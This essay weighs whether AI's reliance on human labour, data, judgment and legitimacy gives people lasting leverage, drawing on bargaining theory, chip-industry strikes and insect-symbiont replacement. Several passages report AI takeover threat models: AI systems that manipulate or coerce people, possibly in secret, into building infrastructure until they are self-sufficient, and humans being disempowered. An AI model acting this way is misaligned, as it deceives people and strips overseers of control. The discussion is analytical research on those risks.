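# Whether AI's Dependence on Humans Gives Humans Lasting Leverage

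## What AI systems need from people, and the claim that this protects us

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot yet keep themselves running. People build the data centres that house them, replace the parts that fail, and hold the permits. People also wrote much of what the systems learned from. One party depends on another for a function if it would lose output or fail when that function stopped, and by this definition AI depends very heavily on humans. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in 2026 that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would reduce its output by 100 percent, however good the machines are.

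Some people find AI's dependence on humans reassuring because they think humans will keep a say in what happens to them as long as AI needs them. Critics answer that humans will be needed only until something cheaper can do their work. The dispute is about leverage, the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold something the other party needs. That party may be an AI system pursuing its own goals, or the company or government that runs the system. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish the two.

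### Four things people supply

The most visible thing AI systems need from people is physical work. People have to do many jobs by hand across the AI stack (everything needed to make and run AI, including mines, chip factories, power plants, data centres and software). Hale (2026) reports in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* that half of the technician jobs US data-centre firms were advertising in early December 2026 had been open for more than a month. In June, Killian (2026) warned in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* that a lack of skilled workers could also slow the construction of data centres, even with billions of dollars available.

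People also supply data: the text and measurements that AI systems learn from, ratings of their answers, and practical skill that nobody has written down. Chip factories rely on this unwritten skill. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, considers what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from malfunctioning.

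Scholars have made a similar claim for themselves. *Replaced by bots?*, an article in Times Higher Education, says in its headline that AI needs academics more than academics need AI. Its examples include AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold and was trained on 147,000 previously solved structures. Nobody can take those structures back, though, so people can bargain only with data they have yet to produce.

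Judgment means deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is any good. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to the startup's account, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, its AI system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The staff then chose related open problems for the system to work on, and Clark adds that people still have to make sense of the results. This is rather weak evidence that people are indispensable, because the system found the proof itself, and picking the next problem from a list of related ones does not look like the hardest part of the job to hand over.

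Legitimacy covers permission, ownership and accountability. Someone has to allow a data centre, someone owns the chips inside it, and someone has to answer in court when a system does harm. American voters limited permission for data centres on 3 November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a count of 41 local measures in 10 states, all of which would restrict data-centre construction. Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters' concerns included electricity bills and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

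### The argument in five premises

The claim that these needs protect people usually comes as a slogan. Spelled out, it requires quite a lot:

1. AI needs a function from humans.
2. No other supplier can provide it as cheaply.
3. Humans can withhold it.
4. Withholding costs the other side more than conceding.
5. All this will stay true.

Therefore humans keep lasting leverage.

Without data-centre technicians, failed servers would not be repaired. The technicians have leverage over their employers today if a robot able to do the same repairs would cost more than they do, if they are free to quit or strike, and if a long outage would cost the operator more than a pay rise. Whether they will have leverage in 2036 depends on the fifth premise. The argument relies mostly on that premise, because the earlier ones describe the present and the conclusion is about the future.

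The argument is stronger than it looks in one respect, because all five premises need to hold for only one function. A critic has to show that at least one premise fails for each of physical work, data, judgment and legitimacy. The premise that fails may differ between functions, and different premises call for different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI needs the function | Counts of the people who keep the AI stack running; how AI systems fare without new human data or human direction |
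| No other supplier is as cheap | The replacement cost, meaning what the same function would cost from the next-best supplier, human or machine: robot prices and reliability, machine-made data, the economics of trade between unequal parties |
| Humans can withhold it | Strikes and forced labour; whether workers or voters can act together; laws that reserve tasks for people |
| Withholding costs more than conceding | Bargaining theory; what happened to workers, soldiers and taxpayers when rulers and employers needed them less |
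| All this will stay true | Biological partnerships in which one partner lost its place; the pace of robotics; how durable the laws are |

A shortage of technicians gives them more bargaining power this year, but it also gives employers more reason to automate the job. In September, *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed reports that Meta was testing robotic arms from several firms to maintain its AI data centres. A trial does not show that the arms are cheaper than people, but it does suggest that Meta is looking for an alternative to technicians, as one would expect of an employer when labour is scarce and expensive.

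Permission works differently because robots cannot vote, but a company can still get around a refusal by finding another town or country that says yes. Forty local refusals probably add up to much less leverage over AI companies than one national refusal would, because a company that loses in one county can apply in the neighbouring one.

Even people who expect humans to remain useful as a source of data for a long time tend to think this will eventually end. An essay in Scientific American names "human feedback provider" as the last job to survive AI, because machines will need people's reactions to serve them well. It also predicts that the job will end once a computer understands people completely, because that computer could then do any human task.

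The Black Queen hypothesis in biology is a general form of this objection. It is the idea that organisms lose resource-intensive functions when their neighbours provide the same benefits as a by-product, and so come to depend on those neighbours. If such dependence lasts only while relying on the neighbour takes fewer resources than the alternatives, then AI's present reliance on people is weak evidence that it will still rely on them once a machine does the job for less.

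### Needed by AI systems, or by the people who run them

"AI needs us" can mean that AI systems with their own goals need humanity. On this reading, they would not kill or abandon people, because they would lose something they cannot get elsewhere. The most direct denial comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be lethal. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on that site, argues that humans are useful for many things but the best option for almost none. In chess, a human and a computer together now play worse than the computer alone. And if a superintelligence wanted diverse viewpoints, it could design AI minds that were far more varied than people and cheaper to run.

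This argument directly challenges the premise that nobody else can supply the function as cheaply, and it is hard to rebut for a true superintelligence with time to build what it likes. But it assumes the AI has already surpassed everyone, so it leaves open how long people would matter to a system that is brilliant at mathematics and still needs an electrician. Chess is a poor guide to that question because moving a piece takes no effort and the board never needs repair.

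The same words can also mean that the owners and governments that run AI need workers and citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses this reading to argue that economies and states have served human interests tolerably well because neither could function without human participation. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of their influence is unintended and comes from the institutions' reliance on human labour and thought. The paper warns of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as machines replace human participation, which could happen without any AI system seizing power.

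One reading can be true while the other is false. If robots ran the whole AI stack except for some awkward repairs that took five thousand people, an AI system with its own goals would still need humans, because it would stop working if it wiped them out. But most governments would no longer need most of their citizens. They could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state funded that way has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

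In a different case, robots do all the work, including repairs, but the AI systems stay obedient and the country stays a democracy. The systems don't need people, but their owners still need planning permission, which gives the voters who grant it some leverage over the owners.

Even the five thousand in the first case might not be in a strong position. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a forum post, offered the mutual dependence of AI and humans as reassurance, but one reader replied that an AI could get human support from slaves or livestock. The AI would then need humans just as much, but they would be unable to withhold their support.

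### From Samuel Butler to a forecasting question

The idea is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published an essay, "Darwin among the Machines", in a New Zealand newspaper. In a passage that The Marginalian (2022) reprints, he called the interests of people and machines inseparable and wrote that machines depended entirely on man to continue their species "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". Butler also thought people would gladly help develop them, since doing so was in their own interest. So the earliest version of the argument already treated the dependence as temporary and gave a reason to expect that people would hasten its end.

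By 2012, nearly 150 years later, the literature had barely grown. An author drafting an academic survey of AI risk had a category called "They Will Need Us" and little to put in it beyond Butler and an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human minds can see truths that machines cannot prove. The author asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, whether they knew of anything better. The author wanted arguments that destroying humanity would deprive an AI of something irreplaceable, and already had enough sources for the economic case that AI would gain by trading with people.

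The replies had little substance. One reader doubted that Butler was worth citing, because relying on a nineteenth-century writer would make the position look like a straw man. Another suggested *The Matrix*, and a third vaguely remembered an argument that AI would spare its creators out of respect. The most persistent contributor argued that a superintelligence would preserve humans to study its own origins, as a clue to what alien civilisations might be like. Others objected that a single generation of humans would provide plenty of data for that, and that simulated people might do instead. One of them added that the argument works only if keeping humans is better than every other use of the same resources that the AI could think of.

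The best answer in the thread came from a reader who had once interviewed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to the reader, Vinge said that it is very hard to remove every dependency from a complex system, and that humans would make a good backup because they would rebuild the machines if the machines were lost. The backup idea seems fanciful, but the remark about dependencies has held up and is close to what people now argue about. The thread also included a passing warning that an AI's need for humans does not guarantee them a good outcome.

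By 2026 the question had changed from whether AI would always need people to when it would stop needing them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone: AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans vanished. In January, she thought such systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Her reasoning in Planned Obsolescence relies on incentives. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate because that would be faster and cheaper. She also expects a period in which a few humans still do scattered jobs and nobody is sure how hard they would be to replace.

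Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens, largely because he thinks robots are a long way from matching the human body in dexterity, durability and cost. Such a wide gap between two people who follow AI for a living is a reason to be cautious about relying on any predicted date.

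Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while humans still did key physical tasks for them, so she does not regard the dependence as a safeguard in the meantime. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to map the whole stack and track that number as it falls. In her published debate with Lee, she said that once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, an AI attempting a takeover might get by with a small group of people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

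## Why being needed is not the same as having leverage

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson explains how one party can need another and still not have to give way to it. He treats power as a property of a relationship between two parties, so calling someone powerful means little until we know over whom. The same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another.

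Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and he sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about what A supplies, and falls as those things become easier to get elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives also matters, so a very expensive substitute hardly weakens A's position. Emerson leaves open exactly how the two variables combine.

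Emerson's "dependence" includes both how much one party needs another and how hard the other is to replace. A data centre depends on technicians in the first sense because it would stop without them, but the second often matters more. Emerson asks whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he thinks availability is decisive. Similarly, an AI company cannot operate without electricians, but one electrician has little power over it if it can quickly hire another.

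Emerson also describes two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends the first but not the second. Emerson predicts that the first child will slowly come to dominate the second, perhaps without either of them understanding why, even though the second is as good a playmate as before. People who work alongside AI could lose leverage in the same way while doing their jobs as well as ever.

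### What the technicians can charge

Suppose a data centre earns 100 a day and would earn nothing without its technicians. Machines could do their work for 30 a day, and the technicians could earn a total of 10 a day in other jobs. Any leverage they have is over the company that runs the data centre. The company will not pay them more than 30, because it could use machines instead, and they will not accept less than 10. If the two sides split the difference of 20 equally, the technicians get 20 a day, which is their minimum of 10 plus half the difference.

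The most the technicians can get doesn't depend on the 100 a day that the data centre earns. If it earned 1,000 a day, a stoppage would cost ten times as much, but the technicians could still get no more than 30. AI can therefore depend heavily on work that humans do, even when the next-best supplier limits what they can charge for it.

The equal split is an assumption that comes from the mathematician John Nash. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, argues that legal scholars often apply it to cases it doesn't fit. It fits when each side keeps the benefit of its alternative during the talks, as when someone selling a house still lives in it. A rival buyer's offer is different, because the seller can collect that money only by ending the talks. Economists reserve the term "outside option" for alternatives like the rival offer. An outside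 option changes the deal only if taking it would be better than the deal the two sides would otherwise reach.

The technicians do better under this rule. If neither side had an alternative, two equally patient parties would share the 100 evenly. Buying machines would leave the company with 70, which is more than 50, so the technicians have to leave it 70 and can keep 30. Their own option of 10 makes no difference because it is worth less than 30. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this prediction on students at the London School of Economics in *An outside option experiment*. The prediction matched the students' deals better than the conventional split did.

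Under either rule, the price of the machines caps what the technicians can get. The cap is less secure if the company also has to haggle over that price. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. They find that the seller sometimes gets less than the buyer who values the good less would have paid. In the data-centre example, the company would pay its technicians more than the machines cost. This can happen if everyone expects the company to go straight back to the same party after talks break down, so that the technicians and the machine supplier hardly compete. Abreu and Manea show that ruling out extreme versions of this behaviour restores the cap.

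Now suppose the cost of the machines falls by 20 percent a year.

| Year | Daily cost of machines | Technicians' pay, equal split | Technicians' pay, outside-option rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 17.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 9.8 | replaced | replaced |

The surplus disappears after about five years, when the machines cost less than the technicians could earn elsewhere. Until then, the technicians' pay falls even though the company depends on them as much as before. It still uses technicians every day and would earn nothing if the work stopped.

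The 20 percent rate is only an illustration. If the cost of the machines fell 10 percent a year, the technicians would keep their surplus for a little over ten years, and at 40 percent for about two. If the cost levelled off at 12, the technicians would keep a small surplus for good. Lasting leverage is therefore possible in this model, but only if the replacement cost stays above what people could earn doing something else.

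The same reasoning applies to leverage over states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state's influence used to rest on its wealth and population size. They expect AI agents that rival a skilled workforce to change this by turning capital into labour. A government with enough chips would then have another source for much of the work its citizens do.

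### Sixty days without machines

The example so far assumes that the company can switch to machines at once. Suppose instead that installing them takes 60 days. If the technicians walk out without warning, the company loses 100 a day until the machines are running, or up to 6,000 in total. The technicians' ordinary pay over the same period would be only 1,200, at 20 a day.

How much of the 6,000 the technicians could win depends on the bargaining. During the stoppage the company earns nothing and the technicians earn 10 a day elsewhere, so a settlement creates 90 a day for the two sides to share. If they split it equally, the technicians get 45 on top of their 10, or 3,300 over the 60 days. That is 55 a day, well above the long-run cap of 30. The price now depends heavily on the company's daily earnings, which had no effect on the long-run price.

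Workers in the AI supply chain used this sort of leverage against an employer in 2026. Samsung Electronics makes memory chips, and demand from AI data centres had raised its first-quarter operating profit by roughly 750 percent. In May, some 48,000 union members were about to begin an 18-day strike, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* reported possible losses of up to 100 trillion won ($66.4 billion) and a settlement about 90 minutes before the deadline. About 78,000 employees became eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each, according to Sobhan's (2026) *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*. If all of them received that much, the bonuses would total about $29 billion, less than half the highest estimate of the strike's losses.

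The Samsung workers could also compare their bonuses with those at the rival chip maker SK Hynix, which their union said had been more than three times larger the year before. In Taiwan, the union at Micron, another memory-chip maker, planned a one-day strike over 2026 bonuses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's Taiwan union will launch a one-day strike this week*.

Short-run leverage does not require rare skills. In June, a strike by South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted work at major chip-factory construction sites. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) warned that a long stoppage could also affect production schedules. Few people would list concrete drivers among the workers AI depends on, yet they could delay chip-factory construction because nobody could replace all of them that week.

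A sudden strike, however, loses leverage once the company orders the machines. The loss the technicians can still threaten falls from 6,000 on the first day to 3,000 after a month and 100 on the last day. The threat also gives the company a reason to prepare for the next one. With machines already standing by, it would have paid 1,200 for the 60 days instead of 3,300, so standby machines are worth up to 2,100 to it for each strike threat it expects. If they cost 1,000, the company would buy them if it expected even one more dispute, but not otherwise.

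Emerson thought unbalanced relationships were unstable because they encourage the stronger side to use its power, which then pushes the weaker side to restore the balance. One way is to find other sources of supply. During a sudden strike, the company is the weaker side, and automation gives it another source of labor.

The technicians could try to make their temporary advantage last by signing a long contract while the company is desperate. The Samsung deal did something like this by setting up a ten-year bonus system for semiconductor workers. But a fixed wage can lead the company to replace the technicians sooner. If a contract holds their pay at 20 a day, the machines become cheaper than the technicians in less than two years. If their pay could fall with the price of the machines, they would keep their jobs for almost five years.

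Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that something similar has happened across the American economy. Rents are the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, such as the extra 10 a day that the technicians get under an equal split. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, employers have the strongest reason to automate jobs with high rents. Using US data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than the workers' time was worth elsewhere. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as one would expect if employers automated high-rent jobs first.

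Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that much of this automation did little for productivity. If the technicians' contract pays 20 a day and the machines cost 15, the company saves 5 a day by replacing them. But if the technicians' time is worth only 10 a day elsewhere, the economy as a whole loses 5 a day. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that such losses cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation over the period. So employers may replace people even where people are the cheaper option for society.

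This is good evidence that jobs paying more than workers could earn elsewhere attract automation. It is weaker evidence that workers attract automation by using their leverage, because the model takes the extra pay as given, whether it comes from unions, licensing rules or employers' own pay policies, and does not include what happens after a strike.

Samsung shows how hard it is to establish a link between workers' leverage and automation in a single case. In June, Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* described the company's plan for chip factories without workers as a way of escaping the union. About 60 partners, most of them equipment suppliers, had joined a platform that would feed production data into an AI system for running the factories. But Samsung (2026) had announced on 1 March, more than two months before the strike deadline, that it would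 move all its manufacturing to "AI-driven factories" by 2030. The May dispute therefore cannot have started the plan, though it may have made it more urgent. Saleem reports that the union's bonus formula runs until 2035, five years past the target date, but it will help only workers who still have jobs.

### Refusing together

The technicians in the example have so far acted as a single group. Suppose a second crew with the same skills in the same town is looking for work. The company can replace the first crew by the next morning for little more than 10 a day, so the 60-day delay no longer protects the first crew. The technicians can get 20 or 30 in normal times, or 55 in a sudden dispute, only if both crews refuse to work for less.

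The main difficulty with the third premise, that humans can withhold what AI needs, is that almost every individual is easy to replace, even if humanity as a whole is impossible to replace, and nobody negotiates on behalf of humanity. Everyone who could do the work would have to refuse together, in every country where a company could hire.

Emerson lists coalitions among the ways a weaker side can improve its position, and he reads Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for one. Coalitions are hard to hold together even after they win. In April 2026, the union at Samsung gained majority status for the first time in the company's history. Within two weeks of the wage deal, its membership fell from a peak of 76,000 to 58,270 and it lost that status (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics' largest union loses majority status as 18,000 members quit*). Workers outside the chip divisions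 complained that the deal favoured chip workers, and a smaller union representing consumer-electronics staff asked a court to block it.

The law can also restrict workers' ability to refuse work. 许 reports in *釜底抽薪！对工会妥协奖金之后，三星押注2030年实现AI无人工厂* that a court in Suwon partly granted Samsung an injunction that barred strikers from affecting chip output and set a fine of about 100 million won a day for violations. The fine, roughly $66,000, was tiny compared with losses that could have averaged more than $3 billion a day, and it probably would not have stopped a determined union on its own. But a government that wanted to prevent a strike could set a much higher fine.

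A party that depends on people can also get their cooperation without conceding what they want. It can pay some of them. If the second crew will work for 15, the company has no reason to offer 30 to both. The party can also deceive people, who have no particular reason to withhold their work if they don't know whom it serves.

Coercion can also lower the technicians' pay. If someone can punish them so that refusing to work leaves them at −30 a day instead of +10, an equal split falls halfway between −30 and 30, at zero. They then work for nothing, even though the data centre still earns 100 a day with them and nothing without them.

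An AI system pursuing its own goals might use the same methods. Cotra thinks such systems could keep control while humans still did key physical work. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. On this view, an AI in control could command human labour until it had built a substitute.

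AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has published an essay replying to this kind of scenario. An AI relies on the people who run its power grid and on chip makers spread across many countries. Persuading or forcing all of them to cooperate seems much harder than winning over a small group chosen for the purpose. The AI also couldn't safely get rid of them until it had tested their replacements. The essay argues that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it hiding its intentions.

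The reply is convincing against the scenario it addresses, in which an AI kills everyone without warning, because that AI would soon stop working too. One commenter objected that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious ways of easing it. More generally, people in today's chip supply chain work because their employers pay them, and nobody has had to persuade them of its ultimate purpose. Their employers, in turn, follow contracts and laws. An AI system that controlled enough companies or governments could inherit those arrangements, and most of the workers might see no change.

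Still, the system would have to keep this up for years across countries that distrust one another, and any country that found out could break the chain. Large numbers of people offer some protection against an AI that has to work in secret, but less against one that already gives the orders.

### When refusal hurts the people refusing

Dependence usually runs in both directions. Emerson equates each party's power over the other with the other's dependence on it, and calls the difference between their powers a power advantage. When two parties depend heavily and equally on each other, neither has an advantage, but each can still do the other great harm.

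Suppose the technicians' bank and hospital run on the data centre, and each day of an outage costs the technicians 40. During a sudden strike, their net payoff would be 10 − 40 = −30 a day. Splitting the 130 a day gained by settling equally would leave them with 35 instead of 55. If an outage cost them 90 a day, they would get 10, the same as in their other jobs, and the threat to strike would gain them nothing. Their dependence on the data centre weakens their position much as punishment does, though nobody has threatened them.

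Much of the harm from a strike falls on people outside the dispute. Samsung accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, and the labour minister stepped in personally a few hours before the deadline. The public's dependence on Samsung may have helped the workers, because the government wanted a quick settlement and a settlement meant bonuses. A government might be more inclined to forbid a strike that would shut down hospitals.

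A permanent refusal works differently from a strike. Wickelgren discusses a miner who has promised to restore a farmer's topsoil. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. If the two split the difference, the farmer could charge $19,000 for releasing the miner from the promise. Wickelgren argues that he can get only $8,000, because once the soil is back he has nothing left to bargain with, and the miner knows that he would prefer any larger sum. (If the miner were unsure how much the farmer valued the soil, he might offer more.)

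The strength of a threat to shut AI systems down for good depends on how well the people making it would fare after the shutdown, however much it would hurt the other side. Their threat is credible if they would be content to live without AI, but has very little credibility if they could no longer manage without it, whether they are bargaining with the company that owns the systems or with the systems themselves.

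The outcome of a temporary refusal depends more on who can hold out longer. The equal split assumes that both sides are equally patient, and they may not be. Patience depends partly on how quickly each side runs out of what the other supplies. AI Impacts puts the working life of an AI chip at about five to seven years, so if people stopped making chips, an AI system could run on its existing ones for a long time. If people stopped maintaining the electricity grid, it might be in trouble much sooner, but so would everyone who needs light, heating and water. Refusals that take effect faster therefore tend to hurt people more.

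This balance can shift without anyone deciding to shift it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extensive delegation to AI could gradually reduce people's ability to direct their own affairs, and that the loss becomes permanent when they have no realistic way to reverse it. Delegation does not have this effect if people keep real decision rights and an alternative to the AI. Emerson adds a reason why they might give up both. People on the weaker side of a relationship often adjust their values until the stronger side's demands stop hurting, which leaves the imbalance in place.

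Human leverage thus depends on both what it would cost AI systems or their owners to do without people and what it would cost people to do without AI. Most of the debate is about the first cost, but the second may be easier to influence. If the technicians' town could run its bank and hospital for 60 days without the data centre, an outage would no longer cost the technicians 40 a day, and they could bargain for 55 again.

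## What biology shows about replacing an indispensable partner

A company that can install machines in 60 days depends on its technicians only briefly, but some insects have depended on the same bacteria for more than 100 million years, and biologists can work out what happened to those bacteria. In this comparison, the insect, as the dependent party, can stand for an AI system with its own goals or for the company or government that runs one. The bacteria stand for people.

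### How microbes come to need their neighbours

Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in sterile seawater enough builds up within a few hours to kill Prochlorococcus, the most abundant photosynthetic microbe in the sea. Most of its relatives in the genus Synechococcus have a gene for an enzyme that breaks peroxide down. The ancestors of Prochlorococcus probably had the gene and lost it.

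*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) explains how a microbe can benefit from losing the gene for an enzyme that breaks down peroxide. Peroxide passes through cell membranes almost as easily as water, so microbes that break it down to protect themselves also lower its level in the sea around them. A cell with such neighbours can do without the gene and save the resources needed to make the enzyme. As more cells lose the gene, those that keep it become indispensable to the rest. The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, a card that players usually try to avoid but that one of them has to hold.

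A gene is worth losing when the saving is larger than the harm. The peroxide enzyme contains iron, and Prochlorococcus needs about 0.2 percent less iron without it, so in water that is short of iron it might grow about 0.2 percent faster. The harm depends on how much protection the cell still gets. In the simplest version of the model, for a cell that could not grow at all unprotected:

share of growth lost = 1 − (protection received ÷ protection needed for full growth)

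Losing the gene therefore benefits the cell only if it still gets more than 99.8 percent of the protection it needs. If it does, even this tiny advantage is enough for the mutant to spread. Morris and colleagues calculate that the descendants of one mutant could make up 99 percent of the world's Prochlorococcus in less than 125 years.

This condition is often not met. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* followed single cells of the gut bacterium E. coli that could no longer make certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. These cells outgrew their neighbours only when the researchers added amino acids or when the neighbours leaked more than a threshold amount.

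The gene also never disappears from the whole community. Once helpers are scarce enough, the next cell to lose it would be harmed more than helped. Morris and colleagues speculate that helpers might have "job security", since the whole community depends on them. That is close to the hopeful argument about AI, but the community depends on the job being done more than on which microbe does it. Any microbe that breaks down peroxide will do, and according to *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, the microbes that protect Prochlorococcus include some of its competitors. If one helper species died out and the others made up the difference, Prochlorococcus would be no worse off.

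### Cicadas that changed partners

A bacterium that lives inside an insect can be much harder to do without, because the insect may have no other supplier. Cicadas feed on xylem sap, a watery plant fluid that lacks several essential nutrients. Many of them get the missing nutrients from two bacteria, which live in a special organ and pass from mother to egg. Sulcia makes most of the essential amino acids, and Hodgkinia makes two that Sulcia cannot, along with two vitamins. A cicada that lost Hodgkinia and had nothing to replace it would presumably die.

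Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas*, examined 219 cicadas from 24 of the 35 species known in Japan. All 24 species had Sulcia, but only nine had Hodgkinia. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead, and no individual had both Hodgkinia and the fungus.

Nobody observed the switch, so the evidence for it is indirect. Matsuura and colleagues saw the fungus inside developing eggs under the microscope, so cicadas inherit it as they do their bacteria. They also sequenced the genome of the fungus from one cicada species and found about 7,000 genes, including those needed to make both of Hodgkinia's amino acids and almost everything else a cicada requires.

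Matsuura and colleagues estimated the number of switches by marking each species' partners on a family tree of the cicadas. In the simplest history that fitted, fungi replaced Hodgkinia at least three separate times. The fungi's own tree did not match the cicadas', as it would have if each fungus had been passed down the generations with its host. The best explanation was that other fungi had later replaced some of these newcomers, again at least three times.

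Two other cicada studies had similar results. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* found the fungus in four of six species and Hodgkinia in the other two. One of the six was also in the Japanese survey. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas* found the same mismatch between the two family trees.

The fungi's closest relatives are parasites that kill cicadas. Hodgkinia itself replaced an older bacterium in cicadas, according to *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of partnerships between insects and microbes. Even Sulcia, whose partnership with these insects goes back up to 260 million years, has disappeared from some leafhoppers. *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae* (Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues, 2016) concluded that a fungus had replaced it.

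How common replacement is depends on the timescale. *Dynamic Acquisition and Loss of Dual-Obligate Symbionts in the Plant-Sap-Feeding Adelgidae* notes that most lineages of sap-feeding insects have gained, replaced or lost an essential partner at some point. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, call replacements rare compared with the rate at which new insect species form. Both can be true because a large group of insects has had hundreds of millions of years to switch partners.

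### Down the rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran also explain why an essential partner may become worth replacing. When bacteria move into an insect, their population becomes far smaller, they pass only from mother to offspring, and they stop exchanging genes with other bacteria. Natural selection is weak in small populations, so slightly harmful mutations build up by chance and useful genes are permanently lost. A strain that multiplies quickly but supplies fewer nutrients can also spread within a single insect.

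The insect cannot live without the bacterium, so it evolves ways to compensate for the genes the bacterium loses. Mealybugs' own genomes, for example, contain genes for building their bacteria's outer envelope. With that help, the bacteria can safely lose more genes, and then they need more help. Bennett and Moran call this an evolutionary "rabbit hole" because there is usually no way back.

The insect's dependence grows as well. Aphids deprived of their bacterium, Buchnera, produce few or no young even on a diet that contains all the nutrients it would have supplied. An insect can therefore need its partner more even as the partner functions less well, and a healthy newcomer can then help it a lot. In an extreme case, the genome of Hodgkinia in some cicadas has broken up into dozens of small circles with only a few genes each.

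Morris and colleagues attribute gene loss in bacteria that live inside hosts mainly to chance. Their Black Queen hypothesis covers losses that help the organism that loses the gene, so it doesn't apply to this decay, although the result looks similar.

A host can also take over some of its partner's functions. Mitochondria, which release energy in the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, and Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that this put the host in control of them. Bennett and Moran think it also helped mitochondria last. Once the genes for copying a mitochondrion are in the nucleus, it can no longer multiply in ways that harm the host. Mitochondria have therefore lasted an extremely long time, but they have lost their independence.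 One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring another way to do the work it needed them for.

A host can use genes that did not come from its partner. Aphids make one protein from a gene they acquired from another bacterium, and send it into the cells of their partner, Buchnera. As with the mealybugs, the insect seems to use the borrowed gene to maintain its partner.

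### Why aphids have kept Buchnera

The bacterium Buchnera began living inside an ancestor of the aphids about 150 million years ago and still lives in nearly all of their 5,000 or so species. Essential partners are therefore not always replaced, even over very long periods. A few aphids have replaced Buchnera, some with yeast-like fungi and one group with a different bacterium. Others still need it but depend on it for less. In the aphid Cinara cedri, a second essential bacterium makes several amino acids that Buchnera makes in other species.

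Aphids have kept Buchnera even though a possible substitute exists. In *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis*, Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu showed experimentally that a bacterium aphids normally don't need can compensate for the loss of Buchnera. In cicadas, the fungus that replaced Hodgkinia also appears able to make the amino acids that Sulcia supplies. Yet all 24 Japanese cicada species still have Sulcia, including the 15 that carry the fungus.

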